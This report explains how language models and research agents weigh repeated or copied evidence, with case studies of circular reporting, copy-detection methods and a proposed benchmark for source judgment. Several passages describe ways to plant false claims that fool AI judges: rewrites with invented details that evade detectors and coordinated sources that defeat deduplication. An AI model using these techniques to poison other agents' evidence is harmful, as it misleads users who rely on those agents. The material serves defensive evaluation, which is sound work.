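The models in these three experiments are all older than the leading ones of December 2026. Newer models can do much better when they know how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 small puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each supplied three reports, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The study varied how far reports from the same source shared their errors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The prompt gave all these numbers, so each puzzle had an exact correct probability.

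The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source were worth, and the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the second and third reports add nothing. If a claim starts at 50%, the source should raise it to 65%, but a weight of 2.9 would raise it to about 86%. GPT-6 Luna erred in the opposite direction and mostly stayed close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 was within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two of the 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. These two models reasoned briefly before answering, while the other two ran with reasoning turned off, so the gap may come from the reasoning as much as from the models.

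Telling models to use only the first report from each source helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were strongly dependent and hurt it when they weren't. It hurt the two best models at every level of dependence except complete dependence, where it made no difference. When the reports were independent, it increased these models' average squared error by about a third. Counting each source once is correct for pure copies, but it discards information when a source's later reports contain something new. Asking the models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm.

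The near-perfect scores also required giving the models the dependence as a number. When Shao and colleagues described it only in words in a follow-up with 998 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. The errors were often small, though. For example, at a dependence of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 gave agreeing reports a weight of 1.9 when the correct weight was 1.7.

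Models that can weigh dependence between sources may not always do so. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which sources disagreed, and measured how much each model's choices changed when one feature of the evidence changed. Making the evidence independent instead of shared moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, Grok 4.3's by 18 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. When the researchers swapped the sources' past records, GPT-6 Sol's choice switched every time. It probably followed the better record so consistently that independence could not affect the result.

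These scenarios had no single right answer, so a low figure does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake. Still, a newer model was far less sensitive than its predecessor to whether sources were independent, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models show some sensitivity to shared sources, but that an unverified claim about where evidence came from can change how much weight a model gives it.

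In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the prompt always stated which reports came from the same source, information a research agent rarely gets. An agent could do the arithmetic correctly and still report the 300-megawatt figure with too much confidence because it failed to detect that both newspapers had reprinted the same wire story.

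## Detecting circular reporting

In circular reporting, a claim from one source reaches a reader by several routes, and the reader mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. Intelligence analysts and Wikipedia editors made this mistake long before research agents existed, and their records are detailed enough to show how the false agreement arose and what could have exposed it.

### A defector with a hundred reports

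In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, mainly because they believed it had mobile factories for making them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this part of the case for war depended on the direct knowledge of one man, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had first noticed him at a refugee centre in 1999.

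The US Defense Intelligence Agency received Curveball's information from a foreign service and passed it on without vetting him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, it circulated almost 100 of his reports. Three other sources each supplied one report about mobile facilities. The October assessment attributed its conclusion to "multiple sensitive sources", so a reader couldn't tell that nearly all the reports came from one person. Daily briefings repeated the claim, which gave senior officials the same impression.

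The other three sources added little. The CIA and a foreign service judged one a fabricator, and the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning in May 2002. But the agency neither withdrew his report nor attached the warning to it, and analysts were using the report again by July. A second source retracted his story in 2003, and the third also proved problematic.

Curveball's supporters argued that they had confirmed parts of his account. A sceptical CIA officer replied that the checks showed only that he had been to a place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Satellite images contradicted him by showing a wall across the path he had described for the trailers, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had built it to deceive observers. In 2004, the CIA obtained travel records showing that Curveball had been abroad when he claimed to be working on the programme, and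 it withdrew all his reports.

Grouping the reports by person would have exposed most of this false agreement. Another claim about Iraq was harder to untangle because the reports shared source documents. In late 2001 and early 2002, the CIA received three reports from a foreign service about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. The CIA later concluded that these documents were forgeries and that the earlier reports had come from them, so they were not independent confirmation, though they could easily have passed for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognized the forgery from mistakes such as a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

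### An invented nickname on Wikipedia

In July 2008, a 17-year-old student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. As a private joke, he added that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source and expected someone to remove the line.

The nickname stayed in Wikipedia's coati article for about six years. *Brazilian aardvark*, Wikipedia's later article about the episode, reports that hundreds of websites repeated the name, as did *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Mail* and books from two university presses. The coati article then cited one of the newspapers as evidence for the nickname. Editors removed the nickname after *The New Yorker* covered the episode in May 2014.

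An editor who checked the citation would have found a real newspaper article that supported the sentence. The best evidence against the nickname was that no mention of it existed online before the student's edit.

People call this kind of loop "citogenesis", after a web comic, xkcd's *Citogenesis*. On the discussion page of Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*, an editor suggested three pieces of evidence for proving that a case is genuine:

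1. The first version of the Wikipedia article that contains the false claim, without a citation.
2. An outside source that repeats the claim.
3. A later version of the article that cites this source.

The order of these dates can rule out a newspaper as Wikipedia's original source even if the newspaper never mentions Wikipedia. *Circular reporting*, another Wikipedia article, gives an example from 2014. An anonymous editor had written that the British comedian Dave Gorman once took a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned this, another editor cited an article in *The Northern Echo*, but the newspaper had published it after the claim appeared on Wikipedia, so it could not have been the original source. Gorman later denied the story on television. The dates alone didn't prove it false, since the newspaper could have asked Gorman.

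### Loops, fan-outs and coordination

False agreement between sources can arise in three ways, which leave different evidence.

| Pattern | How the agreement arises | Evidence it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | A page cites a report that took the claim from an earlier version of the same page | The page contained the claim before the report existed |
| Fan-out | Many reports take the claim from one origin | Links, credits, wording or mistakes lead back to the same place |
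| Coordination | Several sources agree to make the same claim, each in its own words | Shared owners, funding or timing, but often nothing in the text |

The data-centre example is a fan-out. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two early false reports that spread across the web: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a claim that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

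The example would become a loop if the encyclopedia had published the 300-megawatt figure first, without a citation, and later cited a newspaper that had taken the number from the encyclopedia. It would be a case of coordination if the company paid three consultants to publish 300 megawatts as their own estimates, each with a different explanation. None of them would have copied another's text, but their agreement would add no evidence beyond the company's own claim.

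### Tracing a claim to its origin

An evaluator can trace a figure by hand in six steps. The dates and details below extend the invented data-centre example.

1. Follow links and credits. The blog links to the encyclopedia, which cites the first newspaper. The newspaper credits the news agency, whose story attributes the figure to the company. The second newspaper and the trade site credit nobody.
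2. Put the reports in order of date. The press release came out at 9:00 on 4 June, the wire story at 9:40, the trade site's article at noon and the newspapers' articles the next day. The permit file dates from March.
3. Compare the wording. The second newspaper's article is almost identical to the wire story, but the trade site's is not.
4. Compare the details. Every name, date and amount in the trade site's article is also in the press release.
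5. Look for shared mistakes. The press release misspells the name of a nearby village, and the trade site repeats the misspelling. The wire story has the correct spelling.
6. Merge the reports that have the same origin.

The result is a graph with an arrow from each page to the page it took the figure from. The wire story and the trade site point to the press release. Both newspapers point to the wire story, the encyclopedia points to the first newspaper, and the blog points to the encyclopedia. The permit file has no arrows. Following the arrows from any of the six copies leads to the press release.

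When each copy has exactly one arrow, the number of origins is the number of pages minus the number of arrows, here 8 − 6 = 2. An evaluator who misses the trade site's connection has only five arrows and counts three origins, because every missed copy is counted as another independent source.

When an encyclopedia article and a newspaper cite each other, a graph that shows the article as a single point contains a loop, and neither page looks like the origin. Treating each dated version of the article as a separate point removes the loop. The current version points to the newspaper, the newspaper points to an older version, and the trail ends there because the older version has no source. This requires a record of old versions, which Wikipedia keeps but most websites don't.

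The steps also differ in how much they prove. A credit to the news agency is strong evidence of copying. Dates can only rule out some directions of copying, and a date on a web page may show when someone last updated it. The earliest page an evaluator finds may not be the first, because the available evidence may not go back that far.

### Matching the wording

Tracing thousands of pages by hand takes too long, but software can do some of the steps. Comparing the wording is the easiest to automate. Metales and colleagues, whose count of copied news articles appeared earlier, used a standard method that cuts each text into overlapping runs of words called shingles, each five words long in their study.

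The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word article replaces five of its 296 shingles, so the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.97. A one-word change can lower the similarity much more in a short text. "The company expects the centre to draw 300 megawatts" has five shingles, all of which include "centre", so changing that word to "site" lowers the similarity to 0.

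Comparing each of 200,000 articles with all the others would take about 20 billion comparisons. A technique called MinHash shortens the work by reducing each article to a small set of numbers:

1. A mathematical function assigns every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number in each article.
3. It repeats this with other functions. Metales and colleagues used 64.
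4. The share of smallest numbers that match between two articles is an estimate of their similarity.

The estimate works because, apart from rare coincidences, two articles have the same smallest number only when the shingle that produced it is in both. The chance of this equals the articles' Jaccard similarity. If 48 of the 64 numbers match, the estimate is 48/64 = 0.75. The program also groups articles by parts of their number lists and compares only those that match in at least one part.

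Metales and colleagues linked articles from different outlets when their estimated similarity was at least 0.6, then joined the links into chains. These chains don't show which outlet copied which. A chain can also include two articles that don't resemble each other if both resemble a third, though only 5% of chains of three or more articles contained a pair below 0.6.

To test the method, they edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. Then they asked three language models, phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reword the articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Text matching is therefore a good way to find ordinary reprints, but finding no match is almost no evidence that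 an article is independent.

### Comparing names and numbers

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names, places and amounts, while a reporter who does separate research tends to find new ones. Metales and colleagues use this difference in what they call an entity-novelty test. For an earlier report o and a later report r, the score is

novelty = (number of items in r that are not in o) / (number of items in r)

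The items are quoted passages and details such as names, dates and amounts. Each counts once, however often it appears. A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy.

Suppose the press release names the company, its chief executive, the county, 300 megawatts and an opening date in 2028. The trade site's article leaves out the chief executive and adds a competitor's name. One of its five items is new, so its novelty is 1/5 = 0.2 and the test marks it as a copy. A reporter who visited the county office might mention the company, the county and 300 megawatts, plus a permit number, an engineer, a substation and 180 megawatts. Four of these seven items are new, so the novelty is 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and the test marks the article as separate.

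The table shows how often the test marked different kinds of articles as copies.

| Later article | Marked as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details added | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The results for the first three rows are good, but these rewrites were easier to catch because the rewriter was told to keep every name and number. The fourth row gives the results when the rewriter adds a few false names, places and quotes to make the copy look like original reporting.

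The 17% figure matters most for news. Journalists who work from a press release or wire story usually add names and figures of their own, and the test then treats their articles as independent. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these articles but also wrongly flag 5% of the independent ones. Both percentages are approximate because they come from small samples (63 articles from shared sources and 100 independent ones).

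For this group, wording was a better clue than names. The overlap of five-word runs ranked an article from a shared source as more likely to be a copy than an independent article about 90% of the time, while the entity tests did so only 61–63% of the time. Some journalists apparently keep a few long passages from the original. All of these pairs had a similarity below 0.2, far under the threshold for a link, so an evaluator could use a much lower threshold to select pairs for manual tracing.

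More complicated methods didn't clearly improve on entity novelty. The best of the tested embedding models, which convert texts into numbers that represent their meaning, separated model-written rewrites from independent reports about as well, and so did a simple comparison of word frequencies. Adding quoted passages to the names and amounts didn't improve the separation. The entity novelty score also ignores what an article claims about the names in it. "The minister confirmed the plan" and "The minister denied the plan" contain the same entities, so an article that contradicts another can be scored as a copy of it.

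### Shared mistakes

Two good sources may often agree, but they rarely make the same mistake by chance, so a shared mistake suggests copying. Mapmakers and teachers have long relied on this, and *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned it into a calculation.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten possible wrong answers that are equally likely. If the sources are independent, the probabilities for one question are:

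- Same right answer: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Same wrong answer: 10 × (0.2/10)² = 0.004
- Different answers: 1 − 0.64 − 0.004 = 0.356

Now suppose that one source copies each answer from the other with probability 0.8 and otherwise answers independently:

- Same right answer: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768
- Same wrong answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.1608
- Different answers: 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.0712

Dividing the second set of numbers by the first shows how strong each kind of evidence is. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared wrong answer is about 40 times as likely. A disagreement is one fifth as likely, so it counts against copying.

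These ratios multiply across questions. The table starts with a 20% chance that one source copies the other, then updates it after ten questions.

| Same right answer | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 19% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |

One shared mistake is not conclusive evidence that two sources are not independent if they disagree on several other questions, but two shared mistakes are nearly conclusive. Even ten shared right answers are somewhat suspicious, because two independent sources with this accuracy would usually disagree on three or four of the ten questions.

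The ratio of 40 depends heavily on assuming many equally likely mistakes. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, independent sources share a mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the ratio falls to 4.2. A shared common misconception is therefore much weaker evidence of copying than a shared odd misspelling. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for mistakes that are not equally likely.

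### Finding the copies and the truth together

This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, but evaluators often look for copies in order to find that out. Dong and colleagues address this with a program that estimates which sources copied which, uses this to estimate which answers are right, and then updates its estimate of each source's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the accuracy estimates stabilize.

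*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the method with five sources that list where five researchers work. Source A is right about all five, B about three and C about two. D and E copy from C, and E adds a mistake. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers, because C and its copies outvote A and B. Without D and E, the vote is right for two of those three and tied for the third, and A's better record breaks the tie.

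A and B also agree about three researchers, but their shared answers are all correct, and the method gives a 92% chance that they are independent. C, D and E share mistakes, which reveals the copying. The program has to consider copying from the first round. Otherwise, the most copied source wins the first vote, and the program accepts its mistakes as true and can no longer use them as evidence of copying.

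The program still gives some weight to a copier's answers, since the copier may have found some of them independently. Suppose C, D and E certainly copy from one another, and the probability that a copier copied any given answer is 0.8. The first gets one vote, the second 0.2 and the third 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 1.24 votes instead of three.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked its results for 100 randomly chosen books against the names on the covers.

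| Method | Author lists that were right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Allowing for each bookstore's accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Allowing for both | 87% |
| Allowing for both, and for similar spellings and lists | 89% |

Accounting for copying between bookstores helped more than accounting for their accuracy. The bookstores that others seemed to copy most were not especially reliable, and a majority vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58% of the books. The results are good evidence that the method finds better answers but weaker evidence that it identifies the copiers, because the researchers checked the author lists and not how each bookstore had obtained them.

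In simulated data, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple majority vote. Copied mistakes can make a source look accurate, and the method then gives that source more weight. A research agent that learns to trust sites because they often agree with other sites could make the same error.

The method suits databases better than a single research question. Hundreds of bookstores list the same books, so each pair of stores has many chances to share a mistake. Two articles about a data centre may share only a few facts. An evaluator could instead compare two websites across many questions, but this would show that one site often copies the other, not that it copied a particular figure.

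### Removing copies before a model reads them

Once a detector has grouped the copies, an agent can pass only one report from each chain to the model. Metales and colleagues tested this with a simulated stream of news, in which a language model judged which claims a smaller model should learn. The stream contained true claims and lies, and each lie came from one origin with ten verbatim copies. The judging model saw either all the reports so far or only the earliest report from each detected chain, up to ten reports.

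| Judge | Lies accepted, all reports | Lies accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% |

Removing copies lowered the acceptance rate for lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for true claims by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model tends to accept a claim from a single report, and removing the copies still leaves one.

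The results are averages over three simulated streams. With ten streams, the reductions for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly the same. The simulation drew each of the detector's successes and failures at random, using the 92% rate from the test with edited reprints, instead of running the detector on real text.

Replacing the judge with a fixed rule worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only 25% of the true claims. A rule that required two separate chains still let in 57% of the lies, and it accepted half of the true claims because the other half had only one origin.

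This second failure follows from the detector's error rate. The detector catches each copy with probability 0.92, so it catches all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

If the detector misses a single copy, that copy looks like a second chain, which is enough to satisfy the rule. The chance of missing at least one copy grows with the number of copies, and with 20 copies it is 81%. A detector can therefore be right about nearly every page and still find a false confirmation for most widely copied claims.

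The formula assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated, which may be too pessimistic. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles in ten different ways, then ran the entity-novelty test, which missed 6% of the rewrites. If these misses had been unrelated, about 46% of the articles would have had at least one missed rewrite, but only 15% did. Most of the misses came from a few articles that were difficult to match. Twenty articles and one rewriting model are too few to show that this holds generally.

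### The test on real articles

Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles. They inserted each claim as a sentence into the articles that were supposed to report it. The table shows the share of lies that two judges accepted.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
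| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The improvement for reprints is overstated because the researchers had used the same text-matching program to choose the reprinted articles. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. They depend entirely on the entity-novelty test, since text matching alone found none of the 10,260 rewritten copies in the experiment.

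Removing copies also led Phi4 and Llama 3.2 to accept fewer true claims. Phi4's acceptance rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.2's fell from 34% to 24%. Llama 3.2 relies heavily on the number of reports, so the copies had been raising its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

The test is more realistic than the simulation, but the judges still read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim. A real article contains other evidence, and its writer may have checked the claim or added something new. A research agent that filters its search results this way should group the pages separately for each claim, so that it keeps any new facts from an article that is otherwise a copy.

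### What the text doesn't reveal

In these experiments, removing copied articles fails most clearly when sources coordinate. In the test by Metales and colleagues, two outlets spread the same lie without copying each other's articles, so removing copies made almost no difference even though the detectors were working correctly. Detecting coordination requires other evidence, such as who owns the outlets, who pays them and whether they published at the same time. Metales and colleagues suggest some of these signals but did not test them.

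Checking for shared mistakes is not a reliable defence either, because a small group of sources can plant one false answer if its other answers are mostly right. Dong and colleagues simulated groups that tried to replace a true answer with a false one, against 25 ordinary sources. When the group's members copied all their other answers from one source, even 1,000 of them failed. But when that source was otherwise accurate and the members replaced about a fifth of its answers with random ones, four members were enough. Replacing five true answers took more than 700.

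An evaluator cannot find a common origin by searching if nobody published it, as when two reporters relied on the same unnamed spokesperson. In that case, the evaluator can only ask the reporters or treat the articles' independence as unknown.

AI-written pages can create loops that are harder to trace than Wikipedia's. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsupported figure for the data centre's power draw, someone publishes the answer on a website, and a research agent cites that page. If the chatbot then finds the agent's report, the original figure appears to have outside support. Part of this already happens, as Allaham and Diakopoulos found AI search engines citing a site that called itself an AI-powered research tool (described in an earlier section).

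A loop that runs through chatbots would often lack the evidence that exposed the "Brazilian aardvark". Wikipedia keeps a public, dated copy of every version of a page, so anyone can find the student's edit. A chatbot's answer is usually private, and the person who publishes it may not say where it came from. Each model in the loop may also change the wording, which defeats text matching, or add plausible details, which weakens the entity test.

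Provenance standards such as C2PA could help with part of this. C2PA lets publishers attach a signed record to an image or other file, showing who made it and how they edited it. Such a record could establish that a page came from an AI system or that one file is older than another. But a newspaper can correctly sign an article that took its 300-megawatt figure from a press release, so someone would still have to trace the figure itself.

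## Building and scoring a test of source judgment

Someone choosing between two research agents could combine the criteria from the earlier sections into a single test. The test below is a new proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but the test as a whole has no track record.

### Six criteria

For each question, the evaluator prepares a candidate pool, works out the origin of every page in it and records the agent's trace. The last column shows how an agent could fail each criterion in the data-centre example, assuming the county produced its own figure.

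| Criterion | Evidence needed | Score | Failing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the candidate pool | The pool and the pages the agent opened | Share of the pool's origins that the agent reached through at least one page | It opens both newspapers and the trade site but not the permit file (1/2) |
| Checking unfamiliar sources | The trace and a list of publishers the model already knows | Share of unfamiliar sources that the agent looked up before relying on them | It cites the trade site without finding out who owns it (0/1) |
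| Separate grades for source and claim | The agent's two grades, in cases where the right grades differ | Share of these cases in which both grades are right | It calls the company's figure "confirmed" because the company has a good record |
| Tracing to an origin | The true origin of each main claim | Share of main claims that the agent traces to that origin | It names the news agency as the origin of the 300-megawatt figure (0/1) |
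| Counting origins | The evaluator's grouping of the cited pages by origin | Number of origins the agent reports minus the true number | It describes three copies as three independent sources (3 − 1 = +2) |
| Confidence that fits the evidence | The agent's stated probability and, if possible, the right answer | Squared error of the probability, plus the paired tests below | It is 99% sure of 300 megawatts although the permit file disagrees |

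Lower scores are better, and the squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An agent that is 99% sure of a false claim scores 0.99² ≈ 0.98, while one that is 50% sure scores 0.25.

An evaluator can score only what the agent leaves a record of. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing business agents, accepts retrieved sources and tool calls as evidence that an agent followed a required process, but not unrecorded reasoning. The evaluator must therefore ask the agent to write down its grades and its count of origins. Asking may make the agent more careful than usual, so it is worth running some questions without the request.

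One mistake can also lower several scores. An agent that never finds the permit file loses points for coverage and will probably be overconfident too. To separate these problems, the evaluator can run the question again with all eight pages in the prompt. If the agent is still 99% sure, poor searching doesn't fully explain its overconfidence.

For the third criterion, *DeepStress* (2026) offers a useful design. Each time the agent searches, a language model writes a new document for it. The researchers separately control whether the document looks trustworthy, whether it addresses the query and whether its claims are correct. Because a document's appearance can be at odds with its accuracy, an agent that judges claims by appearance will make mistakes. But "trustworthy" here refers to style, structure and web address, so a test of how an agent uses a source's record would also have to supply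 that record.

### Changing one thing about the evidence

In a paired test, the evaluator runs the same question twice and changes only one thing about the evidence. Three such tests cover most of how an agent should treat copied reports. P₁ is the agent's confidence in a claim after one report.

| Change | Score | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of the report | Confidence with copies − P₁ | About 0 |
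| Add a report with a separate origin | Confidence with both reports − P₁ | Above 0 |
| Add copies and reveal their shared origin | Confidence after this − P₁ | About 0 |

In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, one report raised the probability of the 300-megawatt figure to 50%, and a second independent report raised it to 80%. An ideal agent would therefore score 0, +0.30 and 0.

Some increase is reasonable if nothing reveals the copying, so a score of 0 on the first test is ideal only if the reports contain a clue, such as the same wording or a credit to the press release. This justification for an increase does not apply in the third test.

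These scores can be calculated for four models from the acceptance rates that Metales and colleagues published for false claims about invented people. The calculation is the same even though acceptance differs from confidence. A model could go from 55% to 95% sure and answer "True" both times.

| Model | Accepted after one report | Copies | Three different wordings | Copies, shared origin revealed |
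|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | +0.65 | +0.28 | +0.68 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | +0.69 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | +0.12 | +0.36 | −0.64 |

For phi4, three copies raise the rate from 0.21 to 0.90, a score of +0.69. Revealing the shared origin lowers it only to 0.82, still 0.61 above the one-report level. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes the opposite mistake, the overcorrection described earlier. Copies raise its rate by only 0.12, but revealing the shared origin lowers it to 0, which is 0.64 below the one-report level.

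A test that counted only accepted lies would miss this second error. Adding true claims wouldn't reveal it either if the evaluator looked only at overall accuracy. The evidence in this experiment doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so any of these models would get about half right on an equal mix. The evaluator can see that the model overcorrected only by comparing its results with the one-report case.

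The middle column only approximates the test with an independent report. Three differently worded versions from three outlets look more independent than three copies, but Metales and colleagues did not establish that they were. A proper test would need a report that shows evidence of separate work, such as an engineer's own measurement.

An average can also hide changes that cancel each other out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.12 comes from 22 claims that changed from "False" to "True" and 12 that changed the other way, so 34 of its 80 answers changed. For phi4, 55 changed to "True" and none changed the other way. The evaluator should report the number of changes in each direction and include a control in which the added material is unrelated to the claim. When Metales and colleagues placed the three copies among seven unrelated reports, Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 0.71 to 0.40, so some of the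 changes in a paired test may have nothing to do with how a model judges sources.

The number of copies also affects the score. With the note about a shared origin, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.14 for three copies but −0.73 for ten. A neutral note, such as one saying that all the reports appeared on a Tuesday, would help show whether a model responds to the information in a note or treats any note as a warning.

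### Invented worlds, frozen pages and the live web

The evaluator can run these tests on invented pages, on stored copies of real pages or on the live web.

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented world | Whether one change to the evidence changed the answer | How often such evidence occurs on the real web |
| Frozen real pages | How agents compare on the same realistic material | How they cope with pages outside the collection |
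| Live web | What users of a product get today | Why a score changed since the last test |

Paired tests are easiest to build in an invented world, where the evaluator decides which page copied which, but such a world is less realistic. Shah and Ozgur, who planted a false article in one, made every website either clearly reliable or clearly unreliable. They left out sites of middling quality because models in a pilot had trouble telling them apart from the others. Those sites are common on the real web, and they are where a research agent most needs good judgment. Shah and Ozgur describe their invented web as a complement to tests on real pages.

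Saved copies of real web pages preserve the messiness of the web and let an evaluator run the same test on later models. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) replaces commercial search with a search engine over two large public collections of web pages that returns the same ranking each time a query is repeated. Research systems performed about as well with it as with commercial search. The evaluator still has to trace where the pages came from, and some origins will remain unknown.

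A frozen web also allows comparisons that would be hard to interpret on the live web. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, gave five models the same 26 tasks with and without access to web pages stored on or before 1 October 2026. In a follow-up, the researchers told two of the models to research earlier work before writing any code. They gave a control group without web access a matching instruction to draw on prior knowledge, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the web pages from that of the advice to be thorough. An evaluator could use the same design to test whether an agent's look-ups improve its answers.

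A test can also combine stored results with the live web. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues planted misleading pages among stored results from real Google searches and sent unrelated follow-up queries to the live web. This let them control the misleading pages and have those pages compete with real results, although about 30% of the stored genuine results contained only a snippet.

### A benchmark built on frozen pages

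*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) contains 89 web research tasks built on frozen copies of web pages. The median number of pages stored per task ranges from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence. When an agent sends a query, the system runs a live Google search and removes any result it has no stored copy of. A language model then writes new snippets from the stored text. Because the ranking still comes from a live search, the same query could return a different list months later, even though the stored pages stay the same.

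Three of the eight types of task test parts of source judgment:

- **Find a number.** The number must be right, and the source must be at least as reliable as the one in the answer key.
- **Find the original source.** The agent gets a claim and a page that repeats it, and scores 1 if it finds an accepted original and 0 otherwise.
- **Validate a claim.** The agent estimates the probability that a claim is true. One claim is that the median ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search, much like the widely copied comparison discussed earlier.

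The score for validating a claim depends on how close the agent comes to a human analyst:

score = 1 − |agent's probability − analyst's probability| / (the larger of the analyst's probability and 1 minus it)

If the analyst says 20% and the agent says 90%, the score is 1 − 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.13. An agent that always answers 50% would score 0.63 here and at least 0.5 on any claim, so the formula is lenient toward noncommittal agents. It also penalizes an agent that judges the evidence better than the analyst did, as Bosse and colleagues acknowledge.

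Bosse and colleagues tested 11 models on both the live web and frozen pages, which are stored copies of web pages. Nine models scored lower on the frozen pages, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. This is good evidence that frozen pages can replace live ones for ranking models on general research, but weaker evidence that they can do so for source judgment. Bosse and colleagues point out that the path to the right answer is easy to predict and store, while the many paths to wrong answers are much harder to predict. If misleading pages are missing from the stored set, an agent that would have believed them will score too high.

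Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research to the frozen pages, so they tested these products on the live web. They also had to drop about a quarter of the tasks, because those tasks required hiding a page that contained the answer.

FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since expanded it to 169 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led the June 2026 leaderboard with a score of 0.553, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502. In 2025, Bosse and colleagues guessed that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 because of errors and subjective grading, so 0.55 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The overall score also reflects skills such as compiling tables, so separate scores on the three types of task above are a better measure of source judgment.

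### How well graders agree

A program can check which pages an agent opened, but a person has to judge whether a source deserved its grade. A study of the standards for US intelligence reports suggests that one person's judgment isn't enough. After two hours of joint training, fifteen people with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, which counts as good, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90.

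Removing a bad criterion, the one on visual information, helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Three raters reached 0.76 without it, and six reached 0.77 using the full list. The raters also said that the criterion on the quality and credibility of sources covered several things at once, which is a reason to score those things separately. The raters weren't intelligence analysts, and the reports were simpler than real ones. Raters who agree can also share a mistake, so agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct.

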